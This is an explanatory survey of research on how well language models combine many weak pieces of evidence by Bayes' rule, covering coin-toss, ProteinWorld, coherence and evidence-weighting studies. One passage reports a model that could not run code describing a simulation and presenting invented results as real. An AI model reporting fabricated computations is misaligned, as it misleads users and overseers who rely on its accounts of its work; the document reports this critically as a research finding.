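# Do language models aggregate many weak pieces of evidence correctly?

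## What would it mean to pool weak evidence correctly?

Many judgements rest on a large number of clues, none of which would settle the matter alone. A physician weighs a slight fever, a family history and a borderline blood test, and a fraud investigator looks at login times and new payees. Combining such clues into one probability or verdict is aggregation, and people now hand much of it to large language models. Models aggregate when they forecast an election or suggest a diagnosis. They also aggregate as judges, which score or compare the outputs of models or people, and as monitors, which read the record of an AI system's activity and flag misbehaviour. Both of these roles bear on the control of AI.

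Probability theory sets a standard for this work, and the standard is short enough to derive in full.

### The rule

Take a hypothesis H, for instance that a bank account is fraudulent, and an evidence item E, meaning one observation, report or passage that bears on it. The prior is the probability of H before anyone takes E into account, and the posterior is its probability afterwards. Bayes' rule gives the posterior for H and for its negation (the upright bar means "given"):

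P(H | E) = P(E | H) × P(H) / P(E)

P(not-H | E) = P(E | not-H) × P(not-H) / P(E)

Dividing the first line by the second removes P(E), which is usually hard to know. What remains is a relation between odds, where the odds of anything with probability p are p/(1−p):

posterior odds = prior odds × P(E | H) / P(E | not-H)

The last fraction is the likelihood ratio. It tells how many times more probable the item is if the hypothesis is true than if it is false. If 30% of fraudulent accounts show a login in the small hours, and 20% of honest ones do, such a login has a likelihood ratio of 1.5. An item with a ratio of exactly 1 is irrelevant, and weak evidence is an item whose ratio lies close to 1. Logarithms turn the multiplication into addition, so that each further item contributes one more term:

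posterior log-odds = prior log-odds + log LR₁ + log LR₂ + … + log LRₙ

Statisticians call the logarithm of the ratio the weight of evidence. Good, who was Alan Turing's main statistical assistant in 1941, reports in *A. M. Turing's Statistical Work in World War II* (1979) that Turing arrived at it independently during his wartime codebreaking. Turing measured it in decibans, by analogy with decibels. One deciban multiplies the odds by about 5/4, which Good thought was roughly the smallest change human intuition can perceive. The small-hours login provides less than two decibans of evidence.

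The terms add up in log-odds, not in percentage points. Good points out in a later survey, *Weight of Evidence*, that a rise from 50% to 75% and a rise from 75% to 100% are equal in percentage points but very different as evidence. The first requires a likelihood ratio of 3, while the second requires an infinite one. Similarly, the login that raises a 50% suspicion to 60% raises a 1% suspicion only to 1.5%. A model's reaction measured in percentage points therefore has to be interpreted relative to its starting probability.

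The simple sum holds if the items are conditionally independent, which means that once you know whether the hypothesis is true, one item doesn't help predict another. Items may still be correlated overall. *Nonconservative Probabilistic Information Processing Systems* (Edwards, 1966), a report for the US Air Force, gives the example of a Russian army that cancels all leave while Moscow recalls its diplomats. The two events tend to occur together because both follow from the hypothesis, that Russia is preparing for war, so their weights simply add. The weights don't simply add for a left-handed murder suspect and a blow struck from behind and to the left. Handedness links these two facts directly, and together they weigh more than the sum of their separate weights. In other cases the link makes the pair weigh less, as when two reports share a source. The rule still applies in all these cases,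 but each ratio has to take account of the items already counted.

The assumption is harder to satisfy than it looks, because it must hold both among cases where H is true and among cases where H is false. Good notes that this usually requires H and its negation to be "simple" hypotheses, meaning that each fixes the probability of every item of evidence. "Not fraudulent" is rarely simple, because it covers both customers who work night shifts and customers who are travelling. Once one odd login has made a night shift likely, another is hardly surprising.

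### Ten faint clues against one strong one

Suppose that 1 account in 100 is fraudulent. The prior odds of fraud are 1/99, and their natural logarithm is −4.595. An investigator finds ten conditionally independent pieces of evidence, each with a likelihood ratio of 1.5. Each adds ln(1.5) = 0.405 to the log-odds, so together they add 4.055 and bring the log-odds to −0.540. This corresponds to odds of 0.58, or a probability of 37%.

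On a second account the investigator finds a single item with a ratio of 20, such as a payment to a known criminal. Its logarithm is 2.996, so the posterior log-odds are −1.599 and the probability of fraud is 17%. The ten weak clues together are much stronger evidence than this payment. Seven of them would be slightly weaker than it, so it takes eight to outweigh it. The result also depends heavily on the prior. If 10% of accounts were fraudulent, the same ten clues would give a probability of 87%.

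All ten clues in this example point the same way. Real evidence is mixed, and items against the hypothesis enter the sum with a minus sign. Good uses a die that is either fair or loaded to show a six one time in three. Each six doubles the odds that it is loaded, and every other number multiplies them by 4/5. Over 60 throws, a loaded die shows 20 sixes on average. The combined factor is then about 140, which raises a 1% probability that the die is loaded to 58%. But the number of sixes varies by chance, and if the same loaded die shows only 16, the factor is below 4. Even perfect pooling therefore leads to the wrong conclusion in some cases, so a fair test of a model has to cover many cases. One such test is of calibration, which is how closely stated probabilities match how often the events occur.

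### Adding, averaging and taking the strongest

Two other intuitive ways to combine items are to average their strength and to let the strongest item decide. The table applies all three rules to the same numbers, with a prior of 1%. Averaging here means adding the mean log likelihood ratio to the prior log-odds once.

| Evidence | Adding | Averaging | Taking the strongest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten items of ratio 1.5 | 37% | 1.5% | 1.5% |
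| One item of ratio 20 | 17% | 17% | 17% |
| All eleven items | 92% | 1.9% | 17% |

With ten equal items, averaging and taking the strongest both give the answer that a single item would have given. They differ in the last row. Taking the strongest item ignores the ten additional clues, while averaging lowers the probability of fraud from 17% to 1.9%, even though all ten are reasons to suspect it. Averaging works well for smoothing out noise among several estimates that people have made from the same evidence, but it fails here because each clue adds new information.

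Adding gives the wrong answer too if you add probabilities instead of log-odds. Suppose each of ten independent items would, on its own, raise the probability from 1% to 1.5%. Adding the ten half-point increases gives 6%, but the correct answer is 37%. *Split the Labor* (Wu, 2026) examines another popular formula, noisy-OR, which treats each item as a possible sufficient cause of the conclusion. When the items are equally strong, each adds less to the log-odds than the one before (the second adds 1.10 and the fourth 0.76), whereas independent items of equal strength should each add the same amount. Wu regards noisy-OR and adding log-odds as different views of what a source is, and does not rank them. However, noisy-OR cannot let an item count against the conclusion.

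### Reading off a model's belief

To check whether a model follows the rule, a researcher needs to know what probability it assigns before and after the evidence. The easiest way is to ask for a number. A language model produces text in tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and at each step it computes a probability for every possible next token, so a second way is to read the probability it assigns to "yes". A third way is to ask the same question many times and count the answers.

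The probabilities that models state tend to cluster at the ends of the scale. If a model answers 100% before it has seen a supporting clue, the clue can't raise its answer. Jhang (2026), in *Hearsay or Fact?*, gave 15 model set-ups everyday inferences, each followed by one sentence that made the conclusion more or less likely. Asking for five weighted candidate probabilities instead of one number reduced the share of answers at the extremes in every set-up, by 6.5 to 39 percentage points. In the worst case, though, it also reduced how far the probability moved after the added sentence by 13.7 points, in a study where average movements ranged from 16 to 29 points.

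Token probabilities look more objective than stated confidence, and *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?* (2026) cites a review by Steyvers and Peters which found them more reliable. But they also depend on the text that precedes the answer. Kim and Kang (2026), in *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, took answers that five open models had given to factual questions and changed only the text in front of each answer. The answers had an average token probability of 0.15 after a bare question and 0.73 after the prompt that had originally produced them, which asked for a best guess and a probability. The ranking of the answers also changed, and in 8 of 20 combinations of model and dataset, this reversed whether token probability or stated confidence better separated right answers from wrong ones. A claim that one method is better is therefore hard to interpret without the exact prompt.

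Repeated sampling measures how often a model gives each answer, which can differ from the probability it assigns to that answer. A model that puts 60% on a hypothesis and always reports the likelier verdict will answer "yes" every time. *Evaluating LLM-Generated Preference Distributions* (2026) compared sampled choices with stated probabilities for a choice among some 300 airports. The sampled choices were concentrated on very few destinations and differed greatly from the distribution the model stated when asked for the whole distribution at once.

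How much these disagreements matter depends on the model. *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (Smolin and Wilder, 2026) tested each model with 16 differently worded requests about the same case, asking for probability estimates, yes-or-no decisions or bets at given odds. The cases came from kidney-disease screening, the deception game Werewolf and the forecasting of social-science experiments. For the most capable models, one hidden number per case, interpreted as a degree of belief, could predict all the responses, and a single stated probability recovered over 90% of that predictive power. For weak models, a single stated probability recovered much less, and decisions changed when the same stakes were presented as a bet instead of a threshold. In the two models whose reasoning text Smolin and Wilder examined, about half the variation in stated probabilities on a given case came from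 which chain of reasoning the model wrote. A single run is therefore a noisy measurement even where the method is sound, and several runs are better.

Asking related questions in separate chats introduces a further error. Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026), in *From Prompts to Posteriors*, asked three models for probabilities of related events, such as a film passing a certain review score. When each question had its own chat, the answers broke basic laws of probability in more than half the scenarios for almost every model and law tested. When the questions shared one chat, the rate fell to 10% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and to one scenario in 30 for the open model Gemma 4 31B. Experiments that ask for the prior and the posterior in separate chats may therefore count some of this inconsistency as faulty updating.

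Researchers must also choose what to compare the model's numbers with. If the experimenter built the problem, the likelihood ratios are known and the posterior has one right value. For other problems, Filbry and colleagues check whether the model's final probability follows from its own assessments of the individual items. A model can pass this second test with ratios that are badly wrong, so passing is evidence of consistency but not of accuracy.

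### Four places to go wrong

To pool evidence, a model has to find the items, judge how strong each one is, allow for items that share a source, and combine them. In the fraud example, the correct answer is 37% if the ten clues are independent. A model that overlooks five of them and does everything else right arrives at 7%. If it finds all ten but takes each to have a ratio of 1.2, it arrives at 6%, and if it takes each to have a ratio of 2, it arrives at 91%. Small misjudgements compound across many weak clues, which doesn't happen with a single strong one. If all ten clues merely repeat one report, the correct answer is 1.5%, and a model that arrives at 37% has double counted. A model that averages the clues arrives at 1.5% even when they are independent.

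You can seldom tell from the final number which step went wrong, since answers as similar as 6% and 7% can have different causes, so experiments have to test the steps separately. In the main study of Edwards's report, people read invented intelligence reports and judged whether war was coming. Most items were nearly meaningless on their own. One group estimated only the likelihood ratios, which a computer then multiplied, while another group kept a running estimate of the odds in their heads. When the computer reached odds of 99 to 1 for war, the second group typically reached about 4 to 1. Because the scenarios were invented, there was no true answer to show which group was closer. A smaller experiment did have a true answer, because it used two-letter combinations counted from the participants' own newspaper editorials. In that experiment, the computer's combination of human ratios roughly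 matched the ideal calculation.

Phillips and Edwards (1966), in *Conservatism in a simple probability inference task*, found that people usually revise their opinions less than Bayes' rule prescribes, which psychologists call conservatism. Edwards (2013), in *Conservatism in human information processing*, estimated that people need two to five observations to change their opinions as much as one should, mainly because they interpret each observation well but combine them badly. Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler (2024), in *Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals*, showed 500 participants a card from one of two decks and asked which deck it came from. Participants underreacted to strong signals, as in the older work, but treated very weak ones as if they were about twice as strong as they were. Augenblick and colleagues suggest that people can tell which way a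 clue points but know its strength only roughly, so their estimates lean toward a moderate strength.

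## Can models calculate the right answer when the strength of each item is stated?

Combining is the easiest of the four steps to test alone. A researcher can state the prior and the likelihoods in the prompt, or produce the evidence by a process with known probabilities, and then compare the model's answer with the exact one. The simplest such process is a coin with an unknown bias. If every bias is equally likely at the start, and k of n tosses land heads, the probability that the next toss lands heads is

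(k + 1) / (n + 2)

After 3 heads in 4 tosses this gives 67%, and after 48 heads in 64 it gives 74%. One more tail lowers the first estimate to 57% but the second only to 73%. To pool evidence correctly, a model therefore has to account for the number of tosses as well as the proportion of heads.

### Coins and film ratings

*Enough Coin Flips Can Make LLMs Act Bayesian* (Gupta, Corona and colleagues, 2025) measured the probabilities that small open models released before 2025 gave to "heads" and "tails" as the next word. Before seeing any toss, every model favoured heads. Stating the coin's bias in the prompt helped little. Models not trained to follow instructions still gave heads a probability of roughly 60% to 80% whatever bias was stated, and the versions with that training did better mainly when the stated figure was 0% or 100%. Showing the models actual tosses helped more. Three tosses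 brought the predictions of Llama 3.1 8B much closer to the true bias, although even 100 did not close the gap completely. Gupta and colleagues conclude that the models broadly follow Bayes' rule and that most of their errors come from bad priors.

That conclusion is a little generous. To examine how the models update, Gupta and colleagues used a sequence of 100 tosses of a coin whose chance of heads changed halfway from 75% to 25%. Bayes' rule with equal weight on every toss did not fully explain the models' predictions. The fit was much better, and in some cases almost perfect, if each new toss multiplied the weight of all earlier ones by a constant factor below 1. The best-fitting factors ranged from 0.31 to 0.91. With a factor γ, the weights of all tosses can never add up to more than 1/(1−γ), so these models acted as if they had seen at most 1.4 to 11 tosses, however long the sequence.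 Zhang, Yang and Wang (2025), in *Large Language Models as Discounted Bayesian Filters*, found the same discounting of older evidence with dice and with normally distributed numbers. Discounting makes sense if the source changes over time, as it did in both studies, but for a stable source it is an error in the update itself, and a serious one if the evidence consists of many weak items.

*BayesBench* (Samanta, Magesh and colleagues, 2026) tested seven open models, with 3 to 70 billion parameters, on coins whose chance of heads stayed the same. The models saw up to 100 tosses, one per message, and each question included the running totals of heads and tails so that they didn't have to count. Their predictions moved in the right direction, but often by the wrong amount. Small models stayed too close to the middle. Larger models distinguished more clearly between coins with 25%, 50% and 75%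 heads, but often went close to 0% or 100% when the exact answer was far more moderate.

The wording of the question may explain part of this overshoot. The models had to predict the next flip with a single letter, and the best guess for a coin that lands heads 75% of the time is always heads. A model could therefore put nearly all its probability on that letter without overestimating the coin's bias. The small models' answers also depended on how the tosses were presented. Given the same 100 tosses, Qwen 2.5 3B's answers differed from the exact value by an average of 26 percentage points with one toss per message, 15 points with ten per message and 18 points with all 100 in one message.

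In the second type of task in *BayesBench*, a model sees up to 50 film ratings by one user. It must first infer which of four types the user belongs to and then predict the user's rating of another film. Abstract labels replaced the titles, so knowledge of films was no help. Samanta and colleagues measured the total variation distance, the share of probability that would have to move for the model's distribution to match the exact one. For the user's type, this distance fell from 61% in the 3-billion-parameter LLaMA model to 45% in the 70-billion one. For the predicted rating, it rose from 28% to 53%. Some of the distance was unavoidable, because the models saw only each type's average rating per film, whereas the exact calculation used the full distribution of ratings. But every model had the same handicap, so it can't explain why the larger ones identified the user's type better and predicted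 the rating worse.

In the third type of task, the evidence also depends on how a person describes it. Posters on Reddit describe quarrels in a defensive or a self-critical tone, and patients exaggerate their symptoms or play them down. These tasks have no exact answer, only a community verdict or an urgency label. By the middle of the conversation, the strongest models gave about 80% probability to the patient's true reporting style, but they did not reliably correct their urgency ratings for it. Even when patients reported their symptoms accurately, the models labelled between 54% and 95% of "urgent" cases as emergencies.

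### Bets that lose whatever happens

The models in these experiments had to answer immediately. Filbry and colleagues compared immediate answers with answers in reasoning mode, where a model writes out intermediate steps first. They began by checking whether the models' numbers followed the rules of probability. For this they used what philosophers call a Dutch book, a set of bets that each look fair at someone's stated probabilities but together lose money whatever happens.

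In separate chats, Gemini 2.5 Pro gave a 35% probability that China would blockade or quarantine Taiwan before September 2026 and an 88% probability that it would not. These probabilities should add up to 100%, but they add up to 123%. The same model gave a 60% probability that Russia would control at least 70% of the Donbas by the end of October 2026 and an 80% probability that it would control at least 75%. The second probability should not be higher, because if Russia controls at least 75%, it also controls at least 70%. A third kind of test used two wordings of a question about the same event.

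Such contradictions were common across separate chats but much rarer within one. The rates probably overstate the problem. Filbry and colleagues counted every discrepancy, however small, and sampled the answers with some randomness, so two answers to the same question could differ by chance. Some of the rewordings also changed the meaning slightly. For example, a court can block a rule temporarily without striking it down. The low rates within a single chat matter more for evidence pooling, where the prior and the evidence normally appear in the same chat.

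### Twenty Questions and ProteinWorld

Filbry and colleagues then tested updating in two games. In 20 Questions, a model tries to identify an animal by asking yes-or-no questions. The exact probability of a "yes" to a question like "Does it swim?" isn't known for every animal, so the researchers took these probabilities from the model, one animal and one question at a time. A program multiplied them, and the researchers compared the result with the model's rating of how well each animal fitted all the answers so far. The game therefore tests only whether the model's ratings are consistent with its own probabilities.

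ProteinWorld tests accuracy with fictional proteins, attributes and laboratory experiments, so the answers can't come from a model's training data. Each world has eight proteins and six experiments. The prompt states the prior probability of each protein, how each attribute is distributed in each protein, and what the experiments reveal. In the simple version, an experiment reveals the exact value of one attribute. The attribute follows a bell curve with a different centre and width for each protein, and the likelihood of a measurement given a protein is the height of that protein's curve at the measured value. A program called an "oracle" calculates the correct posterior by applying Bayes' rule exactly.

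A smaller world with four proteins illustrates the typical error. After one measurement, the heights of the curves favoured the protein Xylocorein over Nebulase by a factor of 29 and practically excluded the other two. With equal priors, the correct probabilities were 96.7% and 3.3%. Gemma 4 31B, answering without reasoning, gave 64.3% and 35.7%. It picked the right protein and excluded the right two, but its probabilities implied a likelihood ratio of 1.8 instead of 29.

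Filbry and colleagues measured such errors with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is the sum of p × ln(p/q) over all hypotheses, where p is the correct probability of a hypothesis and q is the model's. It measures how much more the truth would surprise you, on average, if you relied on the model's probabilities instead of the correct ones. It is zero if the two distributions are identical, and about 0.32 for Gemma's answer above.

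The measure heavily penalizes a model for ruling out something that is still possible. If a model gives 0% to a protein whose correct probability is 26%, this adds more than 3 to the divergence, even though the researchers replaced zeros with one in a million to keep the result finite. The heavy penalty is justified because Bayes' rule multiplies the old probability by a factor that depends on the new evidence, so a hypothesis at 0% stays there whatever evidence comes later.

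Without reasoning, all five open models that Filbry and colleagues tested diverged substantially from the correct posterior after only a few experiments. Each question or experiment was chosen because it seemed most informative given the model's current beliefs, so a bad update could also make the next one less useful. By the end, every model in both games gave the true answer a probability at least 30 percentage points lower than an oracle that had chosen its own experiments. In 20 Questions, the weaker models' final probabilities for the true answer were close to zero.

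### Writing out the steps

Three of the five models had a reasoning mode, and turning it on removed most of the error. In the simple version of ProteinWorld, these models' divergence stayed close to zero through six experiments, and Gemma 4 31B matched the oracle's performance throughout. For the measurement described above, Gemma gave exactly 96.7% and 3.3%. In 20 Questions, its updates stayed mostly consistent for up to 10 questions.

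The written steps suggest why reasoning helps. Gemma 4 31B listed the proteins and their priors, calculated the height of each bell curve line by line, multiplied and normalised. Without reasoning, a model has to produce the same result in the fixed amount of computation it uses to write out the numbers. The errors that remained with reasoning were arithmetic mistakes, or unfinished answers from models that had reached their token limit. Models also often rechecked a correct posterior for thousands of tokens.

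This changes how much help a model needs from other software. Edwards had people estimate likelihood ratios and left the multiplication to a computer, and a recent system called BED-LLM divides the work similarly. The language model estimates only how probable an answer is given a hypothesis, and ordinary software keeps track of how probable each hypothesis is. When Filbry and colleagues rebuilt this system for 20 Questions, the three models with reasoning did about as well without it, when they were given a simple prompt and handled the whole procedure themselves.

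Reasoning alone was not enough for the hard version of ProteinWorld, in which the attributes influence one another through squares and other non-linear functions, and the experiments are noisy. No formula gives the likelihood, so one has to approximate it, for example by simulating thousands of proteins of each kind and counting how often they produce the observed results. Gemini 2.5 Pro recognised this without any hint. It could not run a simulation, but it described one anyway and reported made-up results. The table shows its answers for a small world after two experiments, when all four proteins were still plausible. The last row gives the divergence for these figures.

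| Protein | Correct | Reasoning only | Reasoning, simulation forbidden | Reasoning and code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chronocortin | 36.0% | 10.2% | 54.6% | 37.2% |
| Glycorectin | 21.6% | 0.8% | 45.4% | 21.4% |
| Luminase | 16.2% | 4.3% | 0% | 14.8% |
| Somatoplexin | 26.1% | 84.7% | 0% | 26.6% |
| Divergence | 0 | 1.1 | 4.9 | below 0.01 |

When told not to simulate, the model stopped inventing results, but it then put average values into the equations and ignored the spread around them. It therefore excluded two proteins that should have received 42% between them, which is why the divergence is even higher. Not all reasoning models invent results. In the same situation, Gemma 4 31B noticed that it couldn't run code and used a numerical approximation instead.

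Giving Gemini 2.5 Pro access to Python fixed this failure. It wrote a correct program that drew a million samples for each protein, and its answers came very close to the correct ones. The small remaining differences are consistent with chance, since the oracle also used random samples in the hard version. The model could already set up the problem correctly and lacked only a way to do the calculation. The made-up simulation is arguably worse for readers than a plain failure, because it looks like the result of a real calculation.

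### How many tosses is a belief worth?

None of this shows whether a model gives the right weight to a large number of items. Li, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested this directly in *Same Answer, Different Future*, again with coins. They gave a model either a list of 64 individual tosses or just the total numbers of heads and tails. They then added 16 new tosses and measured how far the model's estimate moved. A smaller movement means that the model's earlier estimate carried the weight of more tosses.

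Suppose that 32 of the 64 old tosses were heads, and then 12 of the 16 new ones. The correct estimate rises from 50% to 55%. If a model treated the old belief as worth only 9 tosses, its estimate would rise to 65%, and if it treated the belief as worth 151, to 52%. Li and colleagues found these two extremes when they summarized the old tosses for nine open models with 8 to 397 billion parameters, none of which reasoned before answering. When they wrote out the same 64 tosses as a record, the models treated them as worth between 20 and 53. Larger models did not do better. The largest treated the summary as worth 9 tosses when asked for the expected number of heads in the next hundred, and 25 when asked for the probability of heads on the next toss.

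The three smallest models used the proportion of heads in the summary and mostly ignored the stated number of tosses. An increase from 8 to 64 tosses should give a summary eight times as much weight, but the weight changed by a factor of between 0.7 and 3.5. The forgetting that Gupta and colleagues observed also appeared with a stable coin. When Llama 3.1 8B had to continue the sequence of tosses, a record of 64 tosses had the weight of only 17, and the weight hardly grew once the record was longer than 32.

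Li and colleagues suggest that a model keeps no running count of its evidence, and instead works out the strength of its belief again from the text each time it answers. *Bayesian Fine-tuning Yields Language Models that are as Bayesian as their Beliefs Allow* (2026) offers some support. The accuracy of a model trained on Bayesian examples fell by 28% when each prediction could draw only on the latest feedback, but by 16% when it could draw on all the earlier feedback at once. If Li and colleagues are right, replacing a long record with a summary is risky even when every number in the summary is correct, because the model may give the same estimate as before but react too strongly or too weakly to the next piece of evidence. The error can go either way, so no fixed correction would remove it.

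Reasoning also fixed this failure. When three of the open models reasoned first, they wrote down the old counts, added the new ones and answered from the total. The 64 tosses then counted as 58 to 67 tosses in either form. When a model miscounted, its answer followed the incorrect total.

Results for the newest commercial models are mostly good. In the same coin test, Gemini 4 Argon and Claude Opus 5.5 gave both the summary and the record a weight close to 64, while GPT-6 Sol gave the summary only 0.55 to 0.73 times the weight of the record. *Double counting in LLM evidence fusion* (Shao, Rezaei and Kamali, 2026) tested prompts that disclosed how far several reports depended on shared sources. Opus 5.5, which always reasons before it answers, and GPT-6.1 Sol came close to the exact posterior, but two models run without reasoning did not.

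### What a stated likelihood leaves out

ProteinWorld supplies every hypothesis and the probability of every possible result under each one. A fraud investigator doesn't have these probabilities. For example, she doesn't know how often honest customers log in at three in the morning, or how often those who do also add a new payee. Once the likelihood ratios are known, a reasoning model with access to code can combine them, but an ordinary spreadsheet can too.

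The evidence in ProteinWorld is also strong and scarce. A single measurement with a likelihood ratio of 29 outweighs eight clues with a ratio of 1.5 combined, and the game ends after six experiments. Coin tosses are closer to weak evidence. If a coin lands heads either 55% or 45% of the time, each toss has a ratio of only 1.2. But tosses are interchangeable, so the numbers of heads and tails summarise them all, and a model has to do little more than count correctly. Clues about fraud differ in strength, so a count of them would be misleading.

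Longer and more varied sequences seem to be harder. In *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (2026), models playing games against opponents at first updated their beliefs approximately as Bayes' rule prescribes, but deviated from it more as the games went on. Models also disagree about how strong evidence is when its strength isn't stated. In *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?* (2026), models received up to 16 pieces of scientific evidence without any likelihoods, and some changed their beliefs about three times as much as others.

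## Do models update soundly when they must judge the strength of evidence themselves?

A witness statement or a newspaper report has no known likelihood ratio, so there is no exact posterior to compare a model's answer with. Researchers can still test whether the model is consistent by asking for its prior, likelihoods and posterior separately and checking whether the posterior follows from the other two by Bayes' rule.

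### Coherence rises with scale

Imran, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2025), in *Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?*, did this with short pieces of conversation. They measured how probable a model found "Jane Austen" and "William Shakespeare" after the words "My favourite author is", first without further information and then after the speaker had mentioned a preference for social observers. For the likelihoods they reversed the order, and measured how probable the model found the remark about social observers once the speaker had named one of the two authors. This gives two quantities for each pair of answers:

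expected update = log P(remark | Austen) − log P(remark | Shakespeare)

observed update = log posterior odds − log prior odds, for Austen against Shakespeare

Under Bayes' rule, when a model reads a remark, its log-odds between two possible answers should change by the log of the likelihood ratio it assigns to that remark. The Bayesian Coherence Coefficient is the correlation between the actual and required changes, measured here over 6,460 combinations of answers, remarks and conversation openings. It was 0.48 for a GPT-2 model with 0.14 billion parameters and 0.74 for a Qwen 2.5 model with 15 billion. Across all the models tested, the coefficient had a correlation of 0.906 with the logarithm of model size.

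An earlier test by Fluri and colleagues found no such improvement from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4. Imran and colleagues suspect the results differ because the earlier test measured the size of the errors, which can penalize a model simply for making more confident predictions.

A correlation has the opposite weakness, since it ignores the size of the updates. A model that always moved half as far as its own likelihoods require would get a perfect coefficient of 1. For pooling weak evidence, the slope of observed against expected updates is more informative. Imran and colleagues list this slope for ten models, and it ranges from 0.30 to 0.48, whereas Bayes' rule requires 1. With a slope of 0.48, the ten fraud clues, each with a likelihood ratio of 1.5, would raise a 1% suspicion to 7% instead of 37%. Even the 15-billion-parameter Qwen model updated in the wrong direction about a quarter of the time.

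Imran and colleagues do not know why every model updated too little, but they found that the slope was lower where the model considered the remark improbable. Measurement noise may explain part of the shortfall. The probability of a remark depends on its exact wording as well as its content, so the expected updates contain noise unrelated to Austen or Shakespeare, which flattens the fitted line. The models were also small and had no training in following instructions or reasoning, so the slopes are weak evidence about current commercial models. The trend with scale is still good evidence that coherence improves as models grow.

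### Unreliable reports and poker bets

Evidence in ordinary language also varies in reliability. Suppose a source answers yes-or-no questions and is equally likely to be wrong whether the true answer is yes or no. If it is right 95% of the time, its "yes" has a likelihood ratio of 0.95/0.05 = 19. If it is right 60% of the time, the ratio is only 1.5, however detailed and persuasive its report is.

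*From Evidence to Belief* (2025) tested GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o, both now old, with evidence that varied in informativeness and reliability. The models coped well with correct, well-justified information but departed from Bayesian principles when the evidence was coincidental or conflicting. The paper's explanation, which is speculative, is that training text consists mostly of sound information and correct explanations, so models rarely see how to handle a bad argument. That would explain why a model can be good at finding answers but poor at discounting weak reasons for them.

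In poker, a large bet suggests a strong hand, but how strongly depends on how often the opponent bluffs. Ilanyan and Jain, in *Miscalibrated Belief Updates in LLM Agents under Strategic Uncertainty*, collected 1,084 beliefs about the opponent's hand from Llama 3.1 70B in two-player games. They compared each belief with two calculations, one that used only the visible cards and one that also used the opponent's actions. The model's beliefs were closer to the first, which suggests that it underused the betting, but the difference was small (0.014 on a distance scale from 0 to 1).

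A test that relies on a model's stated probabilities can underestimate how well the model grasps the evidence. In *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?*, researchers trained simple classifiers to read the state of a strategic game from a model's internal activity. The beliefs recovered this way were consistently more accurate than the beliefs the model stated.

### When exact calculation does worse

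If a model's updates don't follow from its own likelihoods, a computer can calculate the updates from the likelihoods the model gives. Chen, Jörke and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs are not (consistently) Bayesian*, found that this often makes the results worse.

They measured incoherence with the information processing gap, an idea that goes back to a 1988 analysis by Zellner. An updating rule takes in a prior and a likelihood and puts out a new distribution, and the gap is the information it loses or invents on the way. In Zellner's version it is the Kullback–Leibler divergence again, but averaged over the model's probabilities instead of the correct ones:

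gap = sum over all hypotheses of q × ln(q/b)

where q is the probability that the model gives a hypothesis after the evidence, and b is the probability that Bayes' rule gives, calculated from the model's own prior and likelihoods. Suppose a model puts the prior probability of fraud at 10% and says that 30% of fraudulent accounts and 20% of honest ones show a login in the small hours. Bayes' rule then gives 14%. If the model answers 14%, the gap is zero, and if it answers 30%, the gap is 0.08. Like other consistency checks, the gap does not measure accuracy, as *From Bayes' Rule to Bayes Rules* (2026) points out in a re-examination of Zellner's argument.

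Chen and colleagues compared several ways for models to incorporate evidence. Some produced nearly Bayesian updates, while others seemed to follow a learned rule of thumb. The rules of thumb often led to better performance on the task the beliefs were meant to serve. Chen and colleagues conclude that the models' probabilistic picture of the world is wrong.

The fraud example shows how this can happen. Ten independent clues each have a true ratio of 1.5, and the prior is 1%. A model estimates each ratio at 2, but when it answers directly, its log-odds move only half as far as those estimates imply. The table compares its answer with the alternatives. The last column gives the expected squared difference between the forecast and the outcome (1 for fraud, 0 for none) for accounts with this evidence, so lower is better.

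| Method | Probability of fraud | Squared error |
|---|---|---|
| Bayes' rule with the true ratios | 37% | 0.23 |
| Half-sized updates with the overstated ratios | 24% | 0.25 |
| No update at all | 1% | 0.36 |
| Bayes' rule with the overstated ratios | 91% | 0.53 |

The model's errors in judging the individual ratios and in combining them largely cancel. Calculating the combination exactly removes only the second error, and the result is worse than ignoring the evidence altogether. Double counting overlapping clues would have the same effect, even if the individual ratios were right.

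The errors cancel only when they run in opposite directions, so half-sized updates help a model only if it overrates its evidence. Otherwise they make its answer worse. If the model had the correct ratio of 1.5, half-sized updates would give 7% instead of 37%. If it took each clue to have a ratio of 1.2, exact calculation would give 6%, and half-sized updates would give 2.5%, even further from the correct 37%.

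Chen and colleagues' explanation is plausible, but it is also possible that the likelihoods a model states on request poorly reflect whatever it uses when it answers directly. *Large Language Models Exhibit Human-Like Bayesian Hypocrisy* (2026) compared models' judgements about doctors and nurses with the priors and likelihoods the models had stated. The models updated in the right direction but by the wrong amount. In one of the studies, however, nearly all the likelihood ratios were infinite, which happens when a model says that something never occurs under one of the hypotheses. An exact calculation then gives certainty, and the model may have had good reason not to be certain.

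Either way, the error comes from the inputs to Bayes' rule, not the rule itself. Edwards's newspaper experiment supports this, since applying the rule exactly to ratios that people had estimated came close to the ideal answer. The comparison in *LLMs are not (consistently) Bayesian* could be repeated with ratios corrected against real frequencies. If exact calculation then did better than the rule of thumb, that would show that the misjudged strengths were the problem.

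Models cannot safely rely on intuition. *Incoherent Beliefs & Inconsistent Actions* (2025) found that their probabilities often got worse after they received additional information. In the table's terms, their direct answers often did worse than no update.

### How much of the earlier view survives

The studies so far test whether a model gives new evidence enough weight. A model can also give its earlier view the wrong weight. *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models* (Kawada and Kellis, 2026) measured this in more than ten million trials with twelve open models of up to 70 billion parameters. In the standard set-up, a model receives a problem such as 4 × 28 + 15, and a message from a calculator or a user proposes an answer, such as 137 (the correct answer is 127).

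Let q be the probabilities that the model gives to the possible answers before the message, and p its probabilities afterwards. For the proposed answer v and any other answer y, Kawada and Kellis describe the change as

log [p(v) / p(y)] = w × log [q(v) / q(y)] + t

The left side is the final log-odds. On the right, w is the weight on the model's earlier view, and t is the amount the message adds in favor of the proposed answer. Under Bayes' rule, t is the log likelihood ratio of the message and w is 1, because new evidence adds to the earlier log-odds without rescaling them.

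To estimate w, Kawada and Kellis showed a model different wrong answers to the same problem, some of which it had found more plausible than others beforehand. They then measured how much of this difference remained after the message. The value of w ranged from 0.20 to 0.65 for the nine models in the main arithmetic experiment, and from 0.13 to 0.69 across word problems, logic puzzles and physics.

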